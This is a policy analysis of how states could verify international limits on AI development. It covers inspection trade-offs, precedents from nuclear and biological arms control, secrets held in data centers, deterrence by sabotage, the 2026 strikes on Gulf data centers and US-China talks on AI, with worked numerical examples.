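Here p is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the rival detects one that hasn't yet succeeded. S is the benefit the cheat loses when the deal collapses, which happens if the rival detects the programme or the finished weapon appears. G is what the cheat gains from the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. With the invented values p = 0.1, S = 10, G = 40 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 3, so d must be at least 0.22. Monitoring must be closer when the weapon is worth more, so raising G to 70 raises the minimum d to 0.56.

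The next premise is that the same access can expose weaknesses. An inspector who checks a military base for banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal, so the inspected state cannot safely allow more. Suppose the chance of detection at that limit is 0.4. If the weapon is worth 40, the two states can agree, since any chance of detection between 0.22 and 0.4 would satisfy both. If it is worth 70, no deal is possible, because no level of access is both revealing enough and safe enough.

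Coe and Vaynman's model implies that two states could always make a deal, however tempting the weapon, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance. This is encouraging for AI, where the gain from secretly getting ahead might be very large, but only if inspectors can check compliance without learning much else. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm.

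How much else inspectors learn depends on what other secrets a state keeps in the same place. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office also hid the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to go there. But Saddam had reason to keep them out, because the United States was trying to overthrow him and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had something to hide.

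The Iraqi case supports the trade-off but also exposes a weakness in the model, which assumes that each government knows what the other would lose by being open. Washington largely didn't know this about Iraq. A government that closes a data center to inspectors might likewise be hiding a forbidden training run or an unrelated military secret, and its rival may guess wrong about which.

Inspections can also reveal that a state is weaker than it looks. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because its stocks of war material had become dangerously low. The great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft or armies. A country with many broken or idle AI chips might have a similar reason to keep inspectors out.

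The trade-off probably doesn't explain every failure. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader, also affects whether rivals reach an agreement and how closely they monitor it.

### Silos, biotechnology and data centers

Some technologies make the trade-off worse than others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), explain the difference with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses look alike, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology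 is widely used.

Missile silos are about the best case for arms control because they are easy to distinguish and have few uses. The case was harder in the early 1960s, when Soviet space rockets and long-range missiles used the same boosters and launch facilities. When the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted inspections of both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in silos, while larger space rockets still stood on well-known launch pads, and the United States stopped asking for inspections.

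Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for SALT I. Vaynman and Volpe emphasise that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart, and cite a 1971 American intelligence estimate that distinguished them by their design and launch facilities. Both changes probably helped make the agreement possible.

Biotechnology is close to the opposite case. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory may be full of trade secrets unrelated to weapons. The 1972 ban on biological weapons has no inspection system.

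Nuclear technology lies in between. The same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb, so inspectors need to go inside. But nuclear plants have few other uses and usually stand apart from other military sites, so inspectors learn little about the rest of a country's forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets. They also recognised that Moscow would have less reason to attack if inspections showed that West Germany was not building a bomb. Coe and Vaynman's model mostly leaves out the ways openness can make the inspected state safer.

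Vaynman and Volpe predict that efforts to limit military AI will fail because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be widely used. But they are writing about AI systems and their code, and do not assess data centers. How their argument applies to data centers probably depends on what an agreement limits. Checking a limit on the number of large sites would resemble counting battleships, because the buildings are conspicuous even though they have many uses. Checking a limit on what the chips compute would be closer to the problem with biotechnology, because the same machines can run both permitted and forbidden work.

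A state could make inspections less risky by keeping military work out of the data centers it opens. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) recommends keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. This would make data centers more like the nuclear case, though a rival would then worry more about the military sites that remained closed.

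The evidence for the two variables is good but not decisive. Vaynman and Volpe examined 29 cases, some of them the same technology in different periods. They found that 23 strongly supported their theory, one moderately supported it, and five neither supported nor contradicted it. But they themselves rated both the technologies and the outcomes. One of the 23 strongly supportive cases is the absence of any agreement on motor vehicles, which governments may have had little wish to limit.

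### What could inspectors learn about a data center?

A rival already knows some of what an inspection would reveal, so disclosing it gives away less. The table compares the main secrets at stake with what satellites can show. The last column is a judgment based on how well outsiders can already study these sites.

| Information | How a rival could use it | What satellites may already reveal |
|---|---|---|
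| Coordinates | To plan a strike | Most very large sites, few small ones |
| Total capacity | To judge how large a model the state could train | A rough estimate for the sites they find |
| Bottlenecks | To choose targets for sabotage or trade restrictions | Outdoor power and cooling equipment, but not the internal network |
| Military workloads | To learn which sites the armed forces depend on | Very little |
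| Training methods | To copy them | Almost nothing |
| Routes to the model weights | To steal a finished model | Almost nothing |

Declaring the location of a site like Google's in Omaha would tell a rival almost nothing, since anyone can look it up. Declaring the exact number of chips would tell a rival somewhat more, but outsiders have already published an estimate, so the rival would mainly be getting a precise figure in place of a rough one.

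Declaring small sites gives away more. Satellites would probably miss a cluster of 100 chips, but the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would put it on a register. A single cluster of that size would hardly be worth attacking, but a rival could learn from a complete register how much computing the country had in reserve and which sites to destroy to stop a large training run. Declarations of sites that satellites cannot see would therefore help a verifier most and also reveal the most to a rival.

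The most sensitive secrets are inside the building. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that an inspector checking the size of a training run might ask how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. The answers could also show how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises training.

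A model's weights, or parameters, are a special case because a thief who copies them gets the finished product. A model of 200 gigabytes would fit on a memory card. An inspector would not need to carry the weights out, because learning which computer stores them, or how staff connect to it, could help an intelligence service break in later. Baker and colleagues also count algorithms, training data and customers' data among the information that verification would have to protect.

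### Can better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, argued in August 2026 that better monitoring could leave less room for agreement. His example is a deal in which the United States and China declare in advance any training run above a certain size. The runs would remain legal, and each country would get a warning of what the other was doing. He assumes that both countries want this, which may not be true if one expects a lead in AI to become permanent.

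The same analysis that detects an undeclared run can also extract secrets from harmless-looking reports. A series of reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could combine this information with satellite images, job advertisements and supply records, or store it until it had better AI systems to analyse it.

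Even yes-or-no answers can add up. Suppose a rival may ask whether a site has more than some number of chips, and may choose a new number each time. Each answer can halve the range of possibilities. Since

2¹⁷ = 131,072,

seventeen answers are enough to find the exact number of chips at any site with up to 131,072. An agreement could prevent this by fixing the question in advance, but a fixed question asked every day would still show when the answer changed.

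Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A government worried about espionage restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more worried about espionage.

He finds a precedent in the nuclear test-ban debate. It was physically possible to muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but nobody was sure how practical this would be. Opponents of a ban assumed it would be easy, while supporters stressed the difficulty and the risk of getting caught. Opponents of an AI agreement could raise plenty of similar possibilities, such as a training run spread over many small sites.

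Better monitoring does not always have this effect. Satellites made SALT I possible because they improved detection without putting inspectors inside Soviet bases. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, a new technique helps if it improves detection more than it increases the secrets inspectors learn. It does harm if the same chance of catching a cheat now involves more espionage, because that lowers the ceiling. In the earlier example, a fall in the ceiling from 0.4 to 0.2 would rule out even the easier deal, which needs at least 0.22.

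Nobody has measured which effect would be larger for AI. Daley shows that the harmful effect is possible and presents it as a warning. His argument would be weaker wherever a rival could learn the same secrets without the agreement, for instance by hacking.

### Passing on the answer without the secret

Daley's remedy is what he calls filterability, meaning that evidence of compliance can be separated from everything else. The designers of a monitoring system would have to specify what each device could reveal, and test how much leaks when someone asks many questions or combines the answers with other data. They would limit how long anyone could keep the data. The inspected country would get records it could check, showing what inspectors had collected and passed on, so it would not simply have to trust them to ignore what they saw.

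START I used an older kind of confidentiality, a separate agreement under which the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams but kept them from the public. This was tolerable for silos, which the rival's satellites had already photographed. A similar arrangement could work for the coordinates and floor plans of large data centers. It would not protect training methods or model weights, because the rival receiving them is the one most likely to want them.

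The INF Treaty offers a closer precedent. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere" and the Soviet Union refused. American officials later realised they could not accept their own proposal, since it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. In the second round, the United States asked for access to one missile factory and designed a sensor for the missiles leaving it. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sensor could show whether a missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. American officials knew the Soviet Union might still hide some violations, but thought the arrangement good enough.

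Detecting violations with a sensor would be harder for AI. A missile's type is a physical fact that stays the same as it passes through the gate, whereas a data center's work changes constantly and its owner can disguise it in software. The parties would also have to agree on which properties of a training run count as a violation before anyone could build a device to detect them.

Another way to limit disclosure is to let a neutral body see everything and report only whether a state has complied. Both sides would have to trust the body to report violations and to keep the other's spies out, and the CIA's use of inspections in Iraq shows why they might not trust it. The consensus version of the agreement by Scher and colleagues gives up this protection, since its technical body must share what it learns with both the United States and China. That makes it harder for the body to cover up a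 violation, but each country would have to assume that anything an inspector sees will reach the other.

Computers could do some of the filtering instead. Harack and colleagues propose putting purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and sending the sensitive records to a special data center that both sides have checked. Software there would examine the records and release only the agreed result, such as whether a training run stayed below the limit. They judge that states could not yet verify rules on data center computing this way, but could after about five years of serious effort.

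Much of the equipment is still at an early stage. Some AI chips already have security features that could help, but in 2025 Baker and colleagues listed suitable network taps, power sensors and jointly secured computers among the things still to be designed, identified or built. They expected that a determined state could get around the technical checks until that work had made substantial progress. A network tap also has to read the traffic between chips, which can include the secrets it is supposed to protect, so each side would need to be sure that the other had not tampered with the tap.

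Cryptography can help with part of the problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove a claim without revealing the evidence behind it, so a laboratory might prove that a run was within the limit while keeping its code secret. Under stated assumptions, this limits what a rival can learn from the proof itself, but not what it can learn from the building's power use or from talking to the staff. The proof also cannot show that the laboratory has no other chips.

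Daley reports that researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks. Nobody has shown that such methods would work across a whole agreement, against a government trying to defeat them. He wants laboratories, chip makers and independent scientists in several countries to start testing before governments commit to negotiating positions. The international scientists who prepared the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban worked this way, but took two decades. Daley thinks an AI version would need short cycles of testing and revision, which countries could begin separately or unofficially.

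## Would states give up hiding and dispersal in exchange for restraint?

Even if computers could filter out most secrets, a government that opened its AI sites would make them easier to attack and would give up the option of running a hidden project. In return, it would want its rival to hold back and would need good reason to believe that it was. No two governments appear to have made this trade for AI yet. The evidence comes from arguments about incentives, the response to attacks on Gulf data centers in 2026, and what Washington and Beijing have agreed to discuss.

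### When would a state join, and when would it comply?

A state has reason to join an agreement if

R > E + K.

Here R is the value of the rival's verified restraint, E is the harm the state expects from exposing its own sites, and K is the value of the secret project it could run if it stayed out. With the invented values R = 10, E = 3 and K = 4, the state gives up 7 to get 10, so it joins. If the secret project looked promising enough to be worth 8, joining would mean giving up 11 to get 10, so the state would stay out.

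A rival's restraint is worth less to a state that doubts it. If the state sees only a 60 per cent chance that the rival is holding back, the restraint is worth 6 to it, and it no longer joins even if hiding and dispersal are worth only the lower figure of 7.

Once inside, a state has to decide whether to cheat. Let p be the chance of timely detection, meaning detection before the secret project succeeds. The state gains G if it escapes and loses C if the rival catches it. Cheating does not pay if p × C is greater than (1 − p) × G, which is the same as

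p > G ÷ (G + C).

With G = 4, the probability of detection must exceed 80 per cent if C = 1, but only 50 per cent if C = 4. A heavier penalty can therefore make up for weaker monitoring.

Time matters too. If a rival has a 30 per cent chance of finding a secret project each year, and the project takes three years, the chance of finding it in time is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.

That is enough only with the heavier penalty. If the project takes just one year, 30 per cent is too little with either penalty.

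A state that expects to escape detection can join an agreement, benefit from its rival's restraint and keep the option of cheating in secret. Eagerness to sign is therefore weak evidence that a state will comply, and each government has to believe that the other would lose by cheating. Inspections can support that belief, but Coe and Vaynman's trade-off implies that they may also raise E.

### The case for a bargain

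The best reason for a state to join is fear that a rival will build superintelligence first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole control of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, and that no rival could rely on its promise to behave well. They also think a state could lose control of its own system if it let AI do AI research with little human oversight.

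Suppose winning the race is worth 10 and losing it costs 30. For a state with an even chance, racing is worth

0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 30 = −10,

so it would prefer a reliable agreement under which nobody wins. It would need a better than 75 per cent chance of winning before racing paid. A risk of losing control would raise that figure further.

Another argument is that hiding is expensive. Hendrycks and Khoja say that the largest data centers are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* (Jones, 2026) reports estimates from Larry Hall, who owns a bunker company in Kansas. Hall estimates that building a data center underground in the United States costs more than $2,000 per square foot, twice as much as building one above ground, and takes more than three years, compared with one and a half to three.

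The money is less of an obstacle than it sounds. At the density that Koopmanschap and Barten give for a 10 MW site, a gigawatt of chips would need about 200,000 square metres, or 2.15 million square feet. The shell would cost

2.15 million × $2,000 = $4.3 billion,

of which about half is the extra cost of going underground. Mint's *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* gives an estimate of at least $50 billion for a gigawatt of capacity, including the chips. Burial would therefore add roughly 4 per cent. Hall's price leaves out power and cooling, though, and most of his clients want something smaller than an ordinary data center. Getting rid of a gigawatt of heat from underground is probably the harder problem. The delay might also put off a government that was racing.

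The third argument comes from MAIM's threat of sabotage. If both sides' data centers are vulnerable, neither can count on finishing a secret project, so K is smaller than it looks and C is larger. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A state that did so and refused to talk would reveal hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to start with spying and sabotage and to mature into international verification, because governments won't open their sites without a strong reason.

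How likely is that? Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead. China must expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent). It must then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage or attack (60 per cent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 per cent). Together these give

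0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.25.

The estimates are personal judgments. Raising each one by ten percentage points changes the overall result to 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten changes it to 15 per cent. Delaney also doubts that the arrangement would last without verification, because each side would be tempted to break out first.

### Can rivals see enough to deter each other?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that the United States and China probably could not recognise each other's dangerous projects in time to stop them. Chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch but are poor measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. A breakthrough could also come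 too fast for intelligence agencies to interpret, or occur at one of many laboratories spread over many sites. And a state that spies on a rival to follow its progress might also steal the methods it needs to catch up, which would give the rival a reason to tighten security.

Arnold worries about false alarms as much as missed breakthroughs. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud service, and the United States might take this for a bid for superintelligence and sabotage it. A simple example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose a country has one dangerous project and twenty harmless ones. Its rival recognises a dangerous project 90 per cent of the time and wrongly suspects a harmless one 10 per cent of the time. On average it raises

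1 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 2.9

alarms, of which only 0.9, or about a third, are real. If it attacked on every alarm, most of its targets would be harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that MAIM would reduce the danger because states would discuss what they considered unacceptable, start with mild sabotage and agree on inspections. They add that in most projections, automated AI research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

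This is a good argument for openness, but a weaker one for relying on threats to achieve it. Until states accepted inspections, rivals would be deciding whether to attack based on the poor information that Arnold describes.

Critics also doubt that sabotage penalizes a state much. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it. In the terms used above, C is close to zero. If G = 4 and C = 0.2, the probability of detection has to exceed 95 per cent. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that rivals could keep escalating, and that a state trying to protect its project would have to divert money and effort from research. That would raise C. But carrying out a harsher threat brings a greater risk of war, and a determined state may be less likely to believe it.

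### The case against a bargain

A decisive lead may be worth more than any penalty a rival can impose. If the penalty stays at 4 and the gain from cheating rises to 96, the chance of detection has to exceed 96 per cent to deter it. No proposed system of satellites, inspectors and informants can be relied on to achieve that for small sites. The belief that superintelligence would bring lasting dominance makes a rival's restraint so valuable, but it also makes cheating most tempting.

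The leading state also gives up more. In the example of the race, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would value racing at

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2,

while its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would value it at −22. The rival would be glad to stop and the leader would not. The leader might still agree to a freeze that preserved its advantage, as the Soviet Union kept its larger number of land-based launchers under SALT I. Whether the rival would accept such terms is another matter.

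Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, base their case on this imbalance. They argue that China wants limits because it trails in AI models and chips and would gain from slowing everyone else down. They also argue that China would cheat, with the Communist Party making sure that Chinese companies did not comply while American courts and agencies forced American companies to. They cite Germany after the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union in the Cold War as precedents. They think verification is close to impossible, because a model can write a legal brief in the morning and help with a cyberattack at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory".

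They are right that the law would bind the two countries unevenly, and that a satellite cannot see what a model is doing. The Soviet precedent is more mixed than they allow, since Moscow changed some practices after American complaints in the 1970s. They also go too far in saying that neither chip time nor electricity generation is amenable to inspection. Power plants are among the easiest parts of an AI project to see, and inspectors inside a data center could measure how hard its chips were working. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section containing this argument.)

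Their alternative is for the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, chip-making tools and cloud access. Denial would need much of the same monitoring as an agreement. They cite a case in Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men over an alleged scheme to misstate the destination of servers holding restricted Nvidia chips. If governments can't stop such diversions, a policy of denial would also let some chips through. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on the supply chain has a half-life of five to ten years. A shrinking lead can be a reason to bargain while it lasts, but they want the United States to go as fast as possible instead.

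AI also has no equivalent of the missile submarine, which let the superpowers show each other their silos without losing the ability to retaliate. A state could hide a copy of a trained model, but it would need a great many chips to make full use of it.

Nuclear-armed submarines may be the nearest substitute for hiding and dispersing data centers. Delaney thinks that even a superintelligence would struggle to disable every nuclear weapon before any could be fired, partly because a state can keep its command systems off outside networks. If so, a country that lost the AI race would still be dangerous to attack, and could open its data centers at less risk. But it would also have less to fear from losing, so its rival's restraint would matter less to it. Hendrycks and Khoja are less confident that nuclear deterrence would survive. If it is weaker, opening data centers is riskier and a rival's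 restraint matters more.

### What did the strikes on Gulf data centers change?

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed structural damage, power failures, and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, writing for the Modern War Institute, add that another attack damaged an Oracle data center in Dubai a month later, and that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. Mediafax's *Războiul schimbă strategia globală pentru centrele de date* reports that the United States also hit a data center, which belonged to Iran's Bank Sepah.

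These wartime attacks on banking and cloud services weren't meant to stop a training run, but they support MAIM's claim that data centers are easy to disable. Mint reports that Amazon's damaged sites in Abu Dhabi and Bahrain were still mostly offline more than six months later. That is longer than the delay Delaney requires, though one company losing a few sites is much less than a whole country's AI development stopping.

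The UAE has reacted most visibly. It had planned a single 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 26 square kilometres in Abu Dhabi. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." According to unnamed sources in a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, officials now expect to build a network of data centers across the country instead, and may put some of them underground. NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears* lists other options, including interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and mountain sites for military and other sensitive data.

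Dispersal on this scale would protect the sites from a single attack without hiding them. If the UAE split 5 gigawatts among 25 sites, each would have 200 MW. At 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent that is

200,000 kW ÷ 1.2 kW = 167,000 H100-equivalents,

still in the range that Scher and colleagues consider hard to hide. Bringing every site down to 10 MW, where detection becomes less certain, would take 500 of them. It would also slow large training runs and raise their cost, as Clubic's *Guerre en Iran* points out. Dispersal is more practical for answering customers' questions, which many separate sites can do.

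It is too early to say that the strikes have moved governments in general towards hardening or dispersal. Reuters could not determine how close the UAE was to a final plan, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned. Construction of the first phase continues. Vogt and Kollars note that Saudi Arabia and Oman are still committing to very large data centers. Oracle has proposed building a data center 50 metres underground in Israel, according to Mediafax, but Jones found in March that few companies were building below ground.

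Some of what looks like dispersal began earlier, for other reasons. Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reports that G42 did not originally intend its data centers in Africa, Asia, Europe and the United States as a hedge against war. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were also looking into "digital embassies", servers in another country that stay under the owner's laws.

The United States and China are in a different position, because most of their data centers are at home and an attack on them would be an attack on a nuclear power. Neither appears to have announced a plan to bury or scatter its largest AI sites. But since the strikes, a government asked to publish a list of its data centers must consider the threat from drones as well as a rival's missiles. Brookings warns that even expensive hardening may not protect a data center from repeated swarms of cheap drones,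 or protect the power lines it depends on.

### Where do the United States and China stand?

By late November 2026 the U.S. and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither appeared to have offered to declare its data centers or admit inspectors. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that they had set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Washington. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. They also agreed on a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents. China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

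On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for the dialogue between the US and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two countries to share practices for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

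Trump and Xi went slightly further in Shenzhen on 19 November, when they agreed that a human should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Satellites can't show whether an officer approved an attack, so the promise gives neither side much assurance, though it also doesn't require them to give up any secrecy.

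The next day Trump said that he and Xi would draw up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. Still, his position had shifted since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centers abroad. If he enforced that, more of their chips would be in one country and easier to count.

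Competition continues alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. This behaviour fits a state that values its lead more than its rival's restraint, although the United States may also be strengthening its position for a later bargain. China's interest in cooperation is as hard to interpret, since it might propose the same talks whether it feared AI or wanted to catch up.

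VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, who thought the September summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, told VOA that even the incident channel would require each government to make its own companies report incidents, and both governments to agree on which incidents were serious enough to share. He thought the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

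### Could a smaller bargain work?

A smaller bargain requires each state to give up less. It also needs less monitoring, because states would gain less by breaking it, but it restrains their rivals less.

The easiest step would be to declare only the largest sites, such as those above 100,000 H100-equivalents. Satellites can find most of these anyway, so E and K would both be small. But a list of buildings does not limit what anyone does in them. It would mainly serve as a baseline, so that a rival that noticed an unlisted site of that size could ask about it immediately. States could build just below the threshold, but ten sites with 90,000 chips each would be hard to hide, and the other side could press for a lower threshold.

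Mutual notice of large training runs, the deal that Daley uses as an example, would give each country more useful information. A run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 117 days on 100,000 H100s, so notice at the start would give a rival nearly four months' warning. Because the runs would remain legal, a state would gain little by hiding one. If G = 1 and C = 4, detection has to exceed only

1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 20 per cent.

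The incident channel could carry the notices, though governments would first need laws requiring companies to report their runs. The weakness is that a government alarmed by a run would have four months to object but no agreed right to have it halted. If a single run could produce a decisive lead, the gain from secrecy would also grow, and 20 per cent would then be far too low.

States could instead open up in stages. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, whose members drafted the agreement to halt superintelligence, recommends starting with transparency and confidence-building, then developing verification and adding commitments gradually. Countries that joined would get access to shared computing for approved uses, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and restrictions on chips.

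Suppose full openness exposes a state to 6 units of harm, split equally over three stages. If its rival breaks the agreement after the first stage, the state has suffered 2 units instead of 6. Staging also gives engineers time to test monitoring equipment before anyone relies on it. But a state can't take back what its rival has learned, and the most sensitive access, inside the data center, would probably come last.

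A slow schedule also has to keep up with the technology. If C stays at 4 while progress in AI raises G from 4 to 16, the detection needed rises from 50 to 80 per cent, and monitoring would have to improve at least that fast. The MIRI team similarly warns that better algorithms and chips will make secret projects harder to stop the longer governments wait.

The last option is to allow hardening but ban concealment, as the missile treaties did. This would suit governments alarmed by the Gulf strikes, since they could protect their data centers while a rival could still count them. States would find it easier to join, but might also find it easier to cheat. If hardening cuts a state's exposure from 3 to 1, and the main penalty for cheating is an attack on its data centers, hardening might also cut C from 4 to 1. When G = 4, that would raise the detection needed from 50 to 80 per cent. This is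 why Hendrycks and Khoja want the sites to stay vulnerable.

The problem is smaller if the penalty for a violation is something other than an attack. Concrete does not protect a state from losing its supply of chips or access to foreign markets, or from its rival resuming the race. Negotiators could also ban only underground halls and let owners use interceptors and blast walls, as long as the cooling and power equipment stayed in view. These defenses can stop some cheap drones but would not save a data center from a great power determined to destroy it.
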